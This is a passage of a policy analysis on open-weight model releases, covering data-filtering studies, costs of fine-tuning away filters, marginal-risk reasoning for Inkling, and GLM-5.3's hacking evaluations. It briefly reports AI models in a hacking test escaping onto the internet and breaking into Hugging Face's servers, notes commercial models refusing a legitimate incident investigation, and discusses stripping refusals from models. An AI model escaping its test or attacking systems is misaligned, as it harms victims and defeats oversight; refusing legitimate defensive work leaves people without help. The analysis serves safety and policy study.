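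Two teams then tested how well the exclusion had worked. Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, trained Evo 2 further on viral genomes of the excluded kind. According to Maiwald and colleagues, this improved some abilities that could be misused. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) describes tests of how well a version with 7 billion parameters modelled the excluded sequences and predicted the effects of mutations and the virulence of viruses. *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, a summary of that work from Princeton's technology policy centre (CITP), concludes that harmful knowledge "may persist in the model's hidden layers" and that common techniques can recover it.

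These results weaken any claim that Evo 2 cannot do such work, but they don't show how much excluding viruses from the training data reduced its ability. Nobody knows what Evo 2 would have scored if its developers had included them, so there is no baseline for judging the partial recovery.

Maiwald's team, which included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Oxford and SecureBio, made that comparison for a different kind of model. In October 2026 it published results for protein models trained from scratch, with and without viral proteins, at five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. One test measured how well each model ranked the effects of mutations, where a score of 1 is a perfect match with laboratory data. From the smallest size to the largest, scores on viral proteins rose by 0.196 for the unfiltered models and only 0.071 for the filtered ones. Scores on other proteins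 rose by almost exactly the same amount in both groups. The filter worked as intended, and its effect grew with model size.

However, retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for most of the loss, and in some other families the filter barely changed the mutation test results. A developer that reported only the average would mislead readers about which viruses its filter covered. Fine-tuning on harmless data also undid more of the filtering than it did in Deep Ignorance. When the researchers trained the largest filtered model on laboratory data about non-viral proteins, which the filter permits, it regained 63% of the lost performance on one set of viral tests and 33% on another. Deep Ignorance used Wikipedia text unrelated to biology. People who adapt an open biological model will mostly use biological data, so the protein result is probably closer to real use.

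Further training on the removed proteins restored almost all of the lost performance, and the computing cost less than $80 for the largest model. Maiwald and colleagues left out the cost of finding the data, since most of it is public. They also trained each model only once, and none of their tests measures the ability to cause harm.

### Does the price rise with the size of the model?

In the protein experiments, the cost of regaining the viral language-modelling score rose with model size. At the researchers' own conversion rate, it was roughly $1 for the model with 150 million parameters, $15 for the one with 650 million and between $47 and $79 for the one with 3 billion. The larger models relearned faster per step but had more to relearn.

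In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), Neil Rathi and Alec Radford studied language models of up to 1.8 billion parameters and filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents. Like the protein team, they found that filtering removes more ability from larger models. Roland and colleagues reported the same trend in 2026 for language models of up to 5 billion parameters. But the amount of data needed to undo the filter, as a share of the original training data, grew with size in the protein models, whereas Rathi and Radford had found the opposite.

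That disagreement matters because all these models are small. The follow-up studies used models with fewer than the 6.9 billion parameters in Deep Ignorance, while gpt-oss-120b has about 117 billion. If undoing a filter on gpt-oss-120b took the same share of its original training as the Deep Ignorance attack, 0.055%, it would take about 1,200 processor-hours, or $2,300 at $2 an hour. If the share were ten times larger, the cost would be $23,000, still far below the budget of millions that OpenAI assumed for its simulated attacker. On these assumptions, the computing needed to reverse a filter would stop few serious groups even on a large model, and most of the protection would have to come from the scarcity of data and expertise.

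A developer also can't use the Deep Ignorance result as evidence about its own model. O'Brien's team noted in 2025 that several leading developers mentioned filtering their training data, but none specified exactly what they had removed, how much, or how they had checked the effect. Readers therefore learn nothing about K from a release document that states only "we filtered the data".

### Why hacking is harder to filter than biology

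O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small part of the training data, but not for general tendencies. They offer this to explain why two other teams that filtered out toxic and harmful text sometimes ended up with models that were easier to trick into bad behaviour. A model needs specialist documents to know an obscure result in virology, but it can be rude or attempt a harmful request without them.

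"Deep Ignorance" tested filtering only with biology, but its hypothesis suggests that filtering would work less well against hacking. A company can remove specialist papers about dangerous viruses and still have a model that writes good software and answers legal questions. Hacking, by contrast, is mostly ordinary programming, such as reading unfamiliar code, noticing where a program trusts its input too much, and writing a script and fixing it when it fails. A programmer who repairs a security flaw has to understand the same flaw that an attacker would exploit. If a developer removed all material about security flaws, its model would probably write less secure code, and it could still learn to find flaws from the rest of its programming data.

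OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss fit this explanation, since the model trained for hacking failed mainly because of weaknesses in general competence. Developers are working hard to fix those weaknesses because customers want models that can finish long programming jobs. Fixing them would also make a model better at hacking, even if its training data contained no text about hacking.

An attacker also supplies much of the relevant information when using the model. The target may be a program written after the model's training ended, but the attacker can give the model the code. This resembles the test in which O'Brien's filtered models did well because they were given the answer.

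The boundary between biology and hacking isn't sharp. Much of the biology that a weapons project needs is ordinary laboratory science, as Narayanan and Kapoor argued, and no developer would filter that out of a general model. Some hacking depends on rare knowledge, such as knowledge of old industrial control equipment, and a filter might work there. Rathi and Radford say that classifiers are hard to get right for any information with both good and bad uses, but they still consider filtering the safer option while safeguards added after training remain so weak. For a model good at programming, filtering could support a claim about specialised biology, but the developer would need other evidence for its claim about cyberattacks.

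## Inkling: comparing a new model with those already available

A developer that cannot show its model is incapable of harm can try to show that the model gives people who download it little they didn't already have. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company headed by Mira Murati, relied on this kind of comparison when it published the weights of its first model, Inkling, on 15 July 2026 and those of a smaller version, Inkling-Small, on 30 July. Both accept text, images and sound, and reply in text.

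In *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), Thinking Machines explains that neither model was among the most capable available. It therefore asked mainly whether the weights would add material risk beyond that posed by existing open-weight models, and concluded that this was unlikely. The company also warned that ranking below the most dangerous models is important but not sufficient, because a weaker model can still make harm easier if it is simple to customise, understands speech or runs on hardware that more people can afford.

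### Three kinds of test, few published results

The company's own tests covered weapons-related science and hacking, a broad set of harmful requests, and harmful prompts in 17 languages, given as text, images or audio. The company reports that both models' results were similar to those of other open-weight models.

Four outside organisations had early access to Inkling. Scale AI looked for breaches of the developer's rules on model behaviour, and Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users on subjects such as suicide and eating disorders. FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous abilities in hacking and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Apollo Research examined whether the model would scheme, sabotage work or recognise that it was being tested. According to the developer, the testers found no meaningful risk beyond that of existing open-weight models.

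The third kind of test was a fine-tuning study, meant to find the most harm the models could do. Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) mentions versions of the model with refusals suppressed, but not the extra training in biology and hacking that OpenAI gave gpt-oss. Neither this document nor the *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) gives a score for any dangerous-capability test, names the models used for comparison in biology and hacking, or states what result would have stopped the release, so readers can't check the stated conclusion.

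Both cards do publish scores for general ability and for refusals.

| Test | Inkling | Inkling-Small | GLM 5.2 (open) | GPT-5.6 Sol (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, expert questions, text only | 29.7% | 31.6% | 40.1% | 47.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairing software | 77.6% | 80.2% | 80.0% | 82.2% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, command-line tasks | 63.8% | 64.7% | 82.7% | 89.5% |
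| SimpleQA Verified, factual recall | 43.9% | 20.6% | 38.1% | 71.6% |
| FORTRESS, safe responses to hostile requests | 78.0% | 71.6% | 71.3% | 82.4% |

Z.ai's GLM 5.2 beat Inkling on every reasoning and coding test in the card. These results support the claim that Inkling was not the most capable open model. They are also indirect evidence about hacking, which draws on the same skills, and weaker evidence about biology. Inkling's good FORTRESS score has little bearing on the release decision, since users can train the model to stop refusing.

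The smaller model is a better test of the company's warning about ease of use. In compressed form, Inkling needs at least 600 gigabytes of graphics memory, while Inkling-Small needs 180 and can run on a single high-end processor. Inkling-Small does far worse on factual recall but matches or beats the larger model on most of the reasoning and coding tests. A developer that looked only at capability might miss that the second release let many more people run a model of similar ability. The comparison with available models still favours the company, because DeepSeek V4 Flash, an open model of almost the same size, had the same overall score on the index that the card uses.

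The comparison is least convincing for audio. Inkling scored 56.6% on Audio MC, one of the cards' audio tests, while MiMo V2.5, the only open model from another company with a score on that test, reached 30.4%. A finding that a model adds little to what is already available needs the most support where the model is well ahead of its rivals, but the harmful-audio results are among those the cards do not report separately.

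### Marginal risk in six steps

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues set out this reasoning in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They define marginal risk as the risk that open models add beyond closed models and older technology such as web search. Their framework applies six steps to one threat at a time. The last column of the table gives Thinking Machines' account for comparison.

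| Step | Question | Inkling |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Threat | Who would misuse the model, and how? | Areas of harm named; no attacker described in the model cards |
| 2. Existing risk | How much of this harm can people do without open models? | Existing open models used as the baseline instead |
| 3. Existing defences | What already limits the harm? | General discussion of patching and layered defence |
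| 4. Added risk | What evidence is there that the model adds to the harm, given those defences? | A conclusion, without dangerous-capability scores in the cards |
| 5. Ease of defence | How hard would it be to defend against the addition? | Advice to add filters such as Llama Guard, which an attacker would leave out |
| 6. Uncertainty | Which assumptions does the answer depend on? | Tests called an imperfect proxy for real ability |

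Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues applied the framework to earlier studies of misuse and found the research insufficient to establish the marginal risk of open models. They did not conclude that the risk was low. A developer that finds no evidence of added risk likewise has to be clear about whether it is claiming that the added risk is low or only that the evidence is insufficient to establish it.

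Thinking Machines has been fairly open about this difficulty. It had just based two irreversible releases on estimates of worst-case and marginal risk when it published *Announcing Safety Research Grants* in August 2026. The announcement listed "worst-case and marginal risk estimation" among the open problems and offered researchers up to $50,000 in computing credits.

The US government used marginal risk to consider a broader question, whether to restrict open weights in general. An executive order by President Biden required NTIA, an agency in the Commerce Department, to study models with public weights. The resulting report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), concentrated on risks specific to open weights rather than the risks of AI in general, according to a summary by the law firm Akin Gump. NTIA recommended that the government monitor for emerging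 risks but not restrict the weights of "currently available systems", according to the agency's *FACT SHEET* (2024). That advice covered the models available in July 2024 and left open the possibility of restrictions later. President Trump rescinded the executive order in January 2025.

These three uses of the term have different baselines. Suppose an attacker succeeds at some task 10% of the time with web search, 40% with the best existing open model and 41% with a new one. The new model adds one percentage point over existing open models, but open models as a group add 31 points over web search alone. A single developer can act only on the first figure, while the second is closer to what a government needs to know.

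### Why a comparison is easier to support

A developer that compares a new model with those already available doesn't have to establish an absolute limit on what every affordable variant of it could do. Wallace and colleagues also used this approach for gpt-oss. If attackers already have something as good, withholding the new model protects nobody and forgoes its benefits.

The comparison also removes some uncertainty about the future. A better harness invented in 2028 will probably improve both GLM 5.2 and Inkling, so the developer does not have to predict how much it will raise either score. Flaws in a test may cancel out too, if they affect both models equally.

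But the cancelling works only if the two models respond alike, and Mistral 7B and Mixtral did not when each was paired with Claude 3 Opus. Thinking Machines promotes Inkling as a good base for customisation, so hostile fine-tuning might also improve it more than its rivals. The company's fine-tuning study could show whether this is true if its researchers gave the rival models the same training, but the Inkling cards don't include that information.

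### Six releases and 18 points

The comparison has a more serious weakness when developers use it repeatedly. Suppose the best open model scores 50 on a test of some dangerous ability, and every developer accepts a new model if it scores no more than 3 points above the best one already public. The first release scores 53, which becomes the new baseline. The next five score 56, 59, 62, 65 and 68. All six pass, and the level available to attackers has risen by 18 points:

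level after n releases = 50 + 3n

No developer has broken the rule or misreported a result. Inkling-Small illustrates how ordinary such steps are. It scored 0.3 points above the best rival open model in its card at repairing software and one point above at command-line tasks, though larger open models such as GLM 5.2 were well ahead on the command-line tasks. Both are general tests, but small gains on tests of dangerous capabilities would look much the same.

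Small gains between successive models would also be hard to detect. With 300 results per model and success rates near 50%, a test at the usual 95% confidence level has only about an 11% chance of detecting a true gain of 3 percentage points, but about a 99% chance of detecting a gain of 18. If six models in a row each gained 3 points, each developer could honestly report no significant increase, even though a comparison of the sixth model with the original baseline would almost certainly show a large one.

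Open releases also help developers build later models. Thinking Machines used data generated by existing open models, including Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in the last phase of Inkling's training, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). A model's score on release day doesn't measure this contribution.

Developers could limit the rise in at least three ways. They could fix the baseline at a certain date, cap the total gain from all their releases, or set an absolute threshold. With limits chosen only for illustration, the six releases would fare as follows.

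| Rule | Releases that pass | Highest score published |
|---|---|---|
| At most 3 points above the latest best open model | All six | 68 |
| At most 3 points above the best open model at the start | The first | 53 |
| At most 10 points of added gains in total | The first three | 59 |
| A score below 65 | The first four | 62 |

The fixed baseline is the simplest to check, since everyone can test against the same old model. It becomes unreasonable once a developer outside the agreement publishes a much stronger model. If a model scoring 70 is already on Hugging Face, refusing to publish one that scores 56 protects very little. A cumulative limit works better here because it can leave out gains made by outsiders, but somebody has to track the total and divide the allowance between companies. If the allowance weren't divided, developers would have a reason to publish early and use it up before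 their competitors do.

An absolute threshold is the only one of these rules tied to the harm. An 18-point increase may be harmless if a model scoring 68 still fails at the critical step, while even 3 points may be too many if they get an attacker past it. But the developer has to know what score makes that possible. OpenAI said it had such thresholds for gpt-oss but didn't show them to METR.

A combined rule would avoid some of these problems. A developer could publish any model below the threshold, but above it only one that adds nothing to what attackers can already do. The first company to cross the threshold therefore could not use the comparison to justify publishing, and later companies could match what was already public but not exceed it. This rule would need larger tests than most developers run, because it is hard to show that a model adds nothing. In the example above, a margin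 of error of 3 points would require roughly 2,100 results per model.

The baseline can also change within days. In July 2026 Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the leading American ones. Releasing another model after that was easier to justify by comparison than releasing the same model a month earlier would have been.

### What open models give defenders

In addition to making this comparison, Thinking Machines argues that a safe release depends on what it calls the ecosystem, meaning how well other people can defend themselves. A model might be too dangerous to publish while most software has unpatched flaws, but acceptable a year later if those flaws have been fixed.

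On 24 July 2026, a group of companies made a stronger claim for open models in a letter titled *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. The first version had 25 signatories, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Hugging Face. PPC Land counted 77 within days, and by August there were more than 200, including Google and OpenAI. At the time, there were reports that US officials might restrict Chinese open models.

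The signatories accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that nobody can control the weights once they are released. They argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability to find and repair weaknesses first. They add that outsiders can examine and strengthen an open model, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. Many signatories sell computing power or build products on open models, so they would gain commercially if governments agreed with them.

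Their main analogy is open-source software, which many people inspect and improve. It fits poorly in one respect. Owners of a web server install the corrected version when someone finds a flaw, because they want to be safe, but an attacker who finds an open-weight model helpful has no reason to install a safer version, as the history of Stable Diffusion showed. The signatories also want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", but if a release can't be undone, a demonstrated harm comes too late to affect the decision.

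Their best evidence comes from the attack on Hugging Face that month, when AI models in an internal OpenAI test of hacking ability got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face wanted to use AI to reconstruct the attack from its logs, which meant submitting large numbers of real attack commands. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company says that the safeguards on commercial models blocked these requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Fortune (2026) identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face then ran GLM 5.2 on its own machines, so none of the stolen credentials in the logs had to leave its systems. The work took hours, and the company says it would usually have taken days.

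This is a real benefit, and OpenAI confirms that Hugging Face had begun the work with open models before the two companies' teams made contact. But it is only one case, described mainly by a company whose business is hosting open models. The obstacle was a safeguard that treated defenders as attackers, and the provider of a closed model could lift that safeguard for vetted security teams. That would have to be arranged before an attack, and the logs would still go to another company.

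The law firm Mishcon de Reya argues that the incident counts against keeping models closed, since no open-weight model carried out the attack. The incident does show that closed models can cause serious harm. But OpenAI's security team also noticed the activity from its side, which no developer could have done if a stranger had been running the same models from downloaded weights.

### The case against, and the value of a head start

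Anthropic did not sign the letter. On 27 July its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in an Anthropic post that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He called those without dangerous capabilities a public good and agreed with the signatories on competition and customer control. He rejected their claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was at least as likely.

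His main example is biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while developing and distributing a defence would take years at best. Anthropic sells closed models and would benefit from doubts about open ones, but the argument doesn't depend on who makes it. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, calls safeguards on an open model "effectively meaningless" in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. CBS News found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face by searching for "abliterated", a term for models that someone has modified to stop them refusing requests.

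The difference between hacking and biology is largely one of time. Suppose defenders receive a model H days before attackers do. From the day each side has it, attackers need A days to prepare an attack and defenders need P days to put a protection in place. People are then exposed for:

exposure = P − A − H, or zero if this is negative

If a software company takes 30 days to repair a flaw and get customers to install the update, and attackers take 3 days to exploit it, releasing a model to both at the same time leaves 27 days of exposure. Giving the company a two-week head start reduces that to 13 days, and a month's head start removes it. If defenders instead need two years to produce a vaccine, and attackers still take 3 days, a two-week head start reduces the exposure from 727 days to 713. Even for software, the calculation applies only to customers who install the update, because the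 others remain exposed however long the head start is.

Closed models have given defenders this kind of head start because they have been ahead of open ones. In 2024 the research group Epoch AI estimated that open models lagged by 5 to 22 months, a figure cited in *Beyond the Binary*. Amodei thinks Chinese developers can come within a few months of the American frontier by training on the outputs of closed models. As the lag shrinks, defenders have less time, and they can use it only if the closed models don't refuse their requests.

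Amodei wants rigorous testing before release to settle whether a model favours attackers or defenders, and he would make it mandatory for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Tests can measure A and how much a model speeds up a defender's work in the laboratory, but not how soon thousands of hospitals and small companies would act on that work. NVIDIA, which signed the letter, makes the related point that security depends on permissions, logs and guardrails as well as on the model.

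### Widening access in stages

A staged release is intended to provide the head start. Thinking Machines suggests monitored access through an API, hosted fine-tuning and early access for vetted defenders. At each stage, the company would choose the most open option that the evidence supports and use what it learns to decide on the next one.

OpenAI staged the release of its language model GPT-2, publishing four sizes from smallest to largest between February and November 2019 and looking for misuse between releases. It could not take back the weights it had published, but the early models were the least capable. Developers can instead stage access to a single model, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3.

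A hosted stage lets the developer watch real use and gives defenders time to work with the model. The developer learns little if the stage is too short for anyone to build much. Thinking Machines sees a tension in its own proposal, because each group of defenders given early access also adds to the number of people who might misuse the model.

The company's July releases only partly followed the method. Outside testers saw Inkling early, but the company released the weights to the public on launch day, without a monitored period first. It previewed Inkling-Small the same day and held back the weights for 15 days of further testing. It published its explanation of the release process on 31 July, after both sets of weights were public. If comparable models were already available, a longer wait would have helped defenders little, so releasing Inkling's weights without a monitored period is consistent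 with the company's conclusion about marginal risk. But because the company skipped that step, the releases provide almost no evidence on whether staging works.

"The most open option the evidence supports" does not specify how much evidence is enough. *Beyond the Binary*, by three researchers at the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, recommends that developers open a model only when there is credible evidence that its risks can be effectively mitigated. Under marginal risk reasoning as Thinking Machines used it, a developer may publish if it finds no material increase in risk. The two rules agree when the tests are informative. When the tests are too small or too weak to settle the matter, a developer may still publish under marginal risk reasoning but would have to wait under the stricter rule in *Beyond the Binary*.

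The stricter rule suits a decision that nobody can reverse, and the Brussels researchers rightly refuse to treat the lack of a catastrophe to date as proof of safety. But developers may never be able to meet the rule for a capable general model, in which case the hospitals and researchers who would have used the weights would not get them. The proposal limits this problem by concentrating on advanced models. Among the ten most downloaded open text models in mid-2025, some were about 400 times larger than others, so it makes little sense to require the same evidence for all of them.

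A tiered system also needs someone to run it. The Brussels researchers would have evaluators define thresholds and governments enforce safety standards, because they found company practice uneven and largely voluntary. At the time, one company could judge a model too dangerous to publish while another released its equivalent after minimal evaluation. Under a purely comparative rule, that second model would then become part of the baseline for judging everyone else's releases.

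## GLM-5.3: two weeks of tests, then outside findings

In August 2026, Z.ai, the Beijing company that develops the GLM models, could not point to stronger open-weight models to justify releasing GLM-5.3, as Thinking Machines could when it published Inkling. By Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 was far better at turning software flaws into working attacks than the other open-weight models the company listed. Z.ai kept the weights private for two weeks while it tested the model with security partners, then published them. Outside groups have since run their own tests.

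### The assessments of GLM-5.2

Z.ai had published the weights of its previous model, GLM-5.2, on 16 June, without reporting any test results on hacking or safeguards. Within days, security researchers worried that the model would make advanced hacking help cheaper and easier to get, as Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, downloaded GLM-5.2's weights and ran the model on its own servers. One of its tests, ExploitBench, uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. The model receives a faulty version of V8 and the patch that repairs it, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. Sixteen "flags" mark its progress, from reproducing a crash to running any code the attacker likes.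 CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model captured 21.4% of the available flags, compared with 38.1% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 57.2% for Claude Mythos Preview, two closed models from Anthropic. CAISI rated GLM-5.2 level overall on its cyber tests with Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February.

CAISI also checked when GLM-5.2 refused requests. The model refused most of 30 requests that stated a malicious purpose, but it never refused on ten ExploitBench tasks, where it had to build an attack over as many as 300 turns. Its refusals therefore depended more on how a request was worded than on the work involved. CAISI did not test a version with its refusals removed, and it describes its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. CAISI (2026) released these findings on 17 July, a month after the weights came out.

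In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reached a similar estimate the same month. Its testers gave GLM-5.2 five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, and it did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. They also ran it ten times on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model almost seven months older. A run cost an estimated $46, compared with $85 for Opus 4.5.

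To estimate how far an open model trails closed ones, evaluators find the closed model with the most similar scores and count the months between the two release dates. The result depends on what the tests cover. CAISI had earlier estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, was about eight months behind in overall ability, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. On AISI's short cyber tasks, the same model was only five months behind.

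| Open-weight model | Tester | What the tests covered | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | Overall ability | about 8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI | Short cyber tasks | 5 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Overall ability | about 6 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Cyber tests combined | about 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Short cyber tasks | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Simulated networks | almost 7 |

To combine tests of different difficulty, CAISI places every model on a single scale, on which 400 points mean ten times the odds of solving a task:

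difference in points = 400 × log₁₀(odds of model A / odds of model B)

A model that solves half of a set of tasks has odds of 1 to 1. A model 400 points above it has odds of 10 to 1 and would solve about 91% of the tasks.

AISI had measured gaps of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so open models appeared to be catching up. It cautioned that its result did not predict whether open models would match the unusually large jumps made in April by two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. It had also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, and thought it had probably underestimated them slightly.

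### Two weeks with the weights held back

Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 as a hosted model on 14 August. The company said it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Meanwhile, selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* describes a "trusted access" programme that limited the most sensitive cyber functions to these partners and verified users.

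Much less is public about what the partners tested. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes the delay as two weeks of safety evaluation with vetted security partners. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, gives scores on 16 tests of ability, three of them in hacking, with detailed settings for most. It contains no refusal rates, no results for a modified version of the model and no findings from the partners, so readers cannot tell from it whether the two weeks changed the model. Z.ai disclosed more about hacking than it had for GLM-5.2, but the new information was about the model's abilities, and the company had already announced those scores on the first day.

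Outsiders tested another Chinese model that summer before its weights were due to be published. Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 as a hosted model on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, tested it together and published their results on 23 July in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited which tests they could run, but the results were still informative. Kimi K3 completed the 32-step network attack in one of ten attempts. On ExploitBench it never reached the final stage, running arbitrary code. The best closed models reached that stage on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. Anyone deciding whether to publish Kimi K3's weights could have read these results four days before the deadline, whereas CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.3 came 20 days after Z.ai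 had published the weights.

That publication took place on 28 August, under a licence that requires some large providers to undergo a security review. According to noze's *GLM-5.3*, the clause applies above a threshold of $10 billion and lets Z.ai decide what the review covers. For smaller companies, the terms are much like the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. A smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, has the MIT licence itself. The clause could encourage big cloud companies to monitor their customers, but it would not stop a criminal with a private copy, who would ignore the licence.

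### One base model, two levels of ability

GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai writes on the model card that "every gain comes from post-training". The table shows some of the gains Z.ai reports.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Kimi K3 (open) | GPT-5.6 Sol (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: find known software flaws | 77.2% | 84.5% | 80.0% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench: turn V8 flaws into attacks | 24.4% | 54.4% | 32.2% | 76.5% |
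| ExploitGym: attacks built within two hours, out of 869 tasks | 29 | 105 | 36 | 216 |
| DeepSWE: software engineering | 46.2% | 66.9% | 67.5% | 72.7% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 54.7% | 62.5% | 59.8% | 64.5% |

How big the change looks depends heavily on the test. GLM-5.3's CyberGym score rose by only 7.3 points, partly because there was little room left to improve. All eight models in Z.ai's comparison, open and closed, scored between 77.2% and 84.5%. A developer that relied on CyberGym alone could have mistaken GLM-5.3 for a small update, although its ExploitBench score had more than doubled.

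Z.ai calls the new ability "emergent" and says it grew as the company increased post-training in general. Axios reports that Z.ai also trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise cyber tasks. Both could be true, but the table suggests that the practice mattered. Kimi K3 was about as good as GLM-5.3 at software engineering but scored 22 points lower on ExploitBench, so ordinary programming skill does not seem to explain the whole difference.

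These are the company's own figures, and Baptista and Chen noted at the launch that nobody had independently verified them. The comparison between the two GLM models may not be entirely fair. Z.ai ran GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming harness, but doesn't state which harness produced the score for GLM-5.2. In July, the two government institutes had published ExploitBench scores of 24% for GLM-5.2 and 32% for Kimi K3, which match Z.ai's table after rounding. If GLM-5.2's score came from a weaker harness, post-training accounts for less than the full 30-point gain. The outside tests described below make it unlikely that the harness accounts for most of that gain.

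For anyone testing published weights, the most important fact about these two releases is that they share a base. CAISI and AISI tested GLM-5.2 carefully, and nothing since has contradicted their measurements, but people could also train the model further. If M is GLM-5.2 and the budget B is as large as Z.ai's, the set of reachable variants, V(M, B, t), probably included something close to GLM-5.3 by 14 August, 59 days after the weights came out and four weeks after CAISI released its assessment. In effect, Z.ai had run a worst-case fine-tuning test on GLM-5.2 for commercial reasons, and the result came after the weights were public.

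"Probably" is needed because an outsider would have started from the finished GLM-5.2, while Z.ai could go back to the base model and repeat all of post-training. Z.ai also had its own practice tasks, software for large-scale reinforcement learning and enough processors to train a 753-billion-parameter model. The model card doesn't give the cost, but AISI calculated that GLM-5.2 used about $6 of computing on each short cyber task that it always solved. At that price, an illustrative 100,000 practice attempts would cost about $600,000, not counting the computing needed to update the weights. That is within the budget of millions that OpenAI gave its imagined attacker.

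Good practice tasks may be harder to obtain than computing power. Some of the raw material is public, including ExploitBench and old flaws in open-source software with their fixes, but turning it into thousands of exercises that a computer can set and mark takes engineering skill. Another AI company or a government could probably do this, but most criminal groups could not and would have to wait for someone else to publish the result.

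GLM-5.3 also changes how to read OpenAI's experiment with gpt-oss, in which training on a small set of hacking challenges brought almost no improvement. If Z.ai had trained GLM-5.2 on a similarly small set in June, it might have seen an equally small gain and concluded that the model was near its limit. The comparison is imperfect because GLM-5.2 was a much stronger starting point than gpt-oss. But even Z.ai, which chose the training and could watch its progress, writes that "cyber capability developed faster than we expected".

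### What outside testers measured

On 17 September CAISI published an assessment of GLM-5.3. CAISI called it the most capable open-weight model for cybersecurity so far and estimated that it was about four months behind the leading US systems, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. In July CAISI had also found GLM-5.2's cyber ability comparable to that of a model about four months older. Z.ai had therefore kept pace with the leading closed models for ten weeks without a new base model. Four months before GLM-5.3's weights came out was the end of April, just after the jump that AISI had been unsure open models would reproduce.

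Anthropic's estimate was similar. On 29 September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the model could build complete attacks on its own, as Mythos Preview could. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 produced a complete exploit, meaning a working attack from start to finish, in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 of 410 for Mythos Preview (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*).

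Z.ai, CAISI and Anthropic have all published ExploitBench results, but their percentages count different things.

| Source | What the number counts | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Claude model for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | Average share of attack capabilities reached per flaw, pooled over three revisions | 24.4% | 54.4% | 40.0% (Opus 4.8) |
| CAISI, July | Share of all available flags captured | 21.4% | not tested | 38.1% (Opus 4.8) |
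| Anthropic | Share of attempts that ended in a complete exploit | no figure | 12% | 14% (Mythos Preview) |

Z.ai and CAISI give credit for partial progress, while Anthropic counted only complete successes. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits*, the test has five tiers, and a model can reach several of them without taking control of the target. Z.ai's 54.4% and Anthropic's 12% can therefore both be right, and the difference between them is meaningless.

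Anthropic's comparison is too small to rank the two models. The difference is 1.5 percentage points, and with 410 attempts per model the 95% margin of error is about 4.6 points. Anthropic probably made ten attempts at each of the 41 flaws, which would make the margin wider because attempts at the same flaw tend to succeed or fail together. The 50 successes could be spread over many flaws or concentrated on five or six easy ones, and which it is would matter a lot to an attacker with a different target.

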